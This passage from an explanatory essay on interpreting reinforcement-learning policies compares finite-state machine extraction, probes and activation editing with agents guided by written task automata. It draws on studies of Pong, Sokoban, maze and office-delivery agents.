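In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) object to the final step, merging interchangeable states. Merging preserves the machine's behaviour but can combine situations that mean different things to a person. In their Pong example, four clearly different images all lead to the same state in the smallest machine, so no simple name would fit that state.

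The researchers therefore kept the large machine and simplified only its diagram, for example by drawing a long sequence without branches as a single arrow. In the simplified diagram, one Pong machine with hundreds of states had a single decision point, where the choice depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. When the researchers removed all but one branch, the agent scored just as well. They could do the same at every decision point in all seven Atari games they studied, so a fixed list of moves would have been enough for each game.

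Judging by Koul and colleagues' small Pong machine, the agent seems to need only the current image, whereas judging by the pruned machine, it seems to need only memory. Both can be true because these versions of the games are deterministic. The same moves always produce the same images, so the image and the number of steps taken carry the same information. These two cues always coincide, like the coffee machine and the north-west corner. Danesh and colleagues also computed which parts of the image affected the agent's choice, and the ball and the paddles stood out. A person could easily have taken this as evidence that the agent was following the ball.

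The machines were harder to read when the environment was less predictable. In a simulated moon landing, pruning left 184 decision points in one version of the machine and 230 in another. In Atari games with added randomness, different runs mostly passed through different states.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* raises the more general concern that an agent may act like the extracted machine without working that way internally. One solution is to use the machine in place of the network. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a recurrent network, build a finite-state controller that imitates it, and calculate exactly how well the controller will perform. This requires a complete model of the environment, and the guarantee applies to the controller, not the network.

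### Comparison with a written automaton

Reading a network can provide evidence about the learned goal, which an automaton can't do because it contains only the written task. But the network studies mostly found representations of objects and plans, and the researchers still had to infer the goals. Their methods can also fail to distinguish things that always occur together. For example, a probe trained to find the direction of the coffee machine, using only offices where the machine is in the north-west corner, would work equally well on a network that tracks only the corner. Mini and colleagues could distinguish the cheese from its usual location because they moved the cheese.

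Researchers can also learn the mouse's preference by moving the cheese, without looking inside the network. Looking inside helps explain that preference by showing whether the network represents the cheese at all and which activations influence the choice. It can also reveal a plan before the agent acts, which is useful when carrying out the plan would be dangerous.

The two approaches take very different amounts of work. A designer can write the delivery table in minutes and reuse it with a newly trained agent. Building reliable detectors may take much longer, but they can be reused too. Mini and colleagues searched 128 channels by eye and still missed some of the mechanisms that track cheese. Bush and colleagues had to guess which facts the network might represent before they could train a probe. Researchers may have to repeat much of this work for each new network, although Taufeeque and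 colleagues found similar mechanisms in four other Sokoban networks, partly with automatic labelling.

Editing an automaton has steered agents more reliably than editing a network, at least when a planner chooses the actions. Araki and colleagues' planner apparently followed every edit to the robot arm's rules, whereas edits to the Sokoban network succeeded between 56% and 99% of the time, in levels the researchers designed for the purpose. But editing an automaton can't correct a coffee subpolicy that heads for the corner, while editing the network might. Subtracting the top-right vector, the most direct attempt at such a correction in the maze network, did not work.

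The delivery table stays the same size however large the policy network is, although automata grow with the complexity of the task. Inspecting channels by eye, by contrast, becomes impractical in large networks, so researchers increasingly use software to find the directions to edit. *RoboIRS* (2026) does this for general-purpose robot policies. It trains a linear classifier to distinguish activations in successful runs from those in failed ones, then uses the classifier's weights as a steering vector. Poupart and colleagues' results are a reason to check whether such a vector influences the decisions that lead to success or only reflects what happens afterwards.

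*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also used probes on a language model that navigates a grid. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the agent and its goal. After the model had reasoned about its move, its activations carried less information about the map and more about the next action. Probe results can therefore depend on when researchers sample the activations.

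### Possible checks on automaton-guided agents

No published study seems to have used these tools on a policy network trained with a written task automaton. *Program Machine Policy* (2023) comes close. In it, a neural network chooses which short, readable program the agent runs next. The paper uses Koul and colleagues' method to extract a state machine from that network. In an automaton-guided agent, however, the switching is already readable and the subpolicies are opaque.

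In Allchin's experiments, by contrast, the experimenter knew the task automaton but the agents did not receive its state. Allchin read the state with a probe, and also edited the activations to represent a different state and checked whether the agent switched to the action that the automaton predicts. Seven agents trained with an extra objective of predicting the true state switched in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random edits of the same size. On a task where agents learned from reward alone, the rate ranged from 4% to 47% across five training runs, and in two runs it was no better than with random edits. A probe may therefore find the state in an agent that makes little use of it.

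This test is simpler with an automaton-guided agent because the machine state is one of the network's inputs. An experimenter could give the network the input for "has coffee" before the agent has coffee. If the agent then walks to the office, it is using the machine state.

A probe could also reveal which item an agent will fetch first when it has to deliver both coffee and mail. If the agent was trained with counterfactual experience, nothing outside the network shows this. The automaton's logs record which item came first in each past run, so they could supply the probe's training labels without extra labeling work. To test whether the "coffee" subpolicy responds to coffee, the experimenter could look for activations that change as the coffee machine moves, then replace them with activations from another office layout. This would require an agent that sees its surroundings, which the standard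 office agent does not.

Learned detectors may need the same scrutiny, since a coin detector can learn the same mistake as the policy. Moving the coin while recording the detector's activations would show whether the detector responds to the coin, even if the policy never goes near it.
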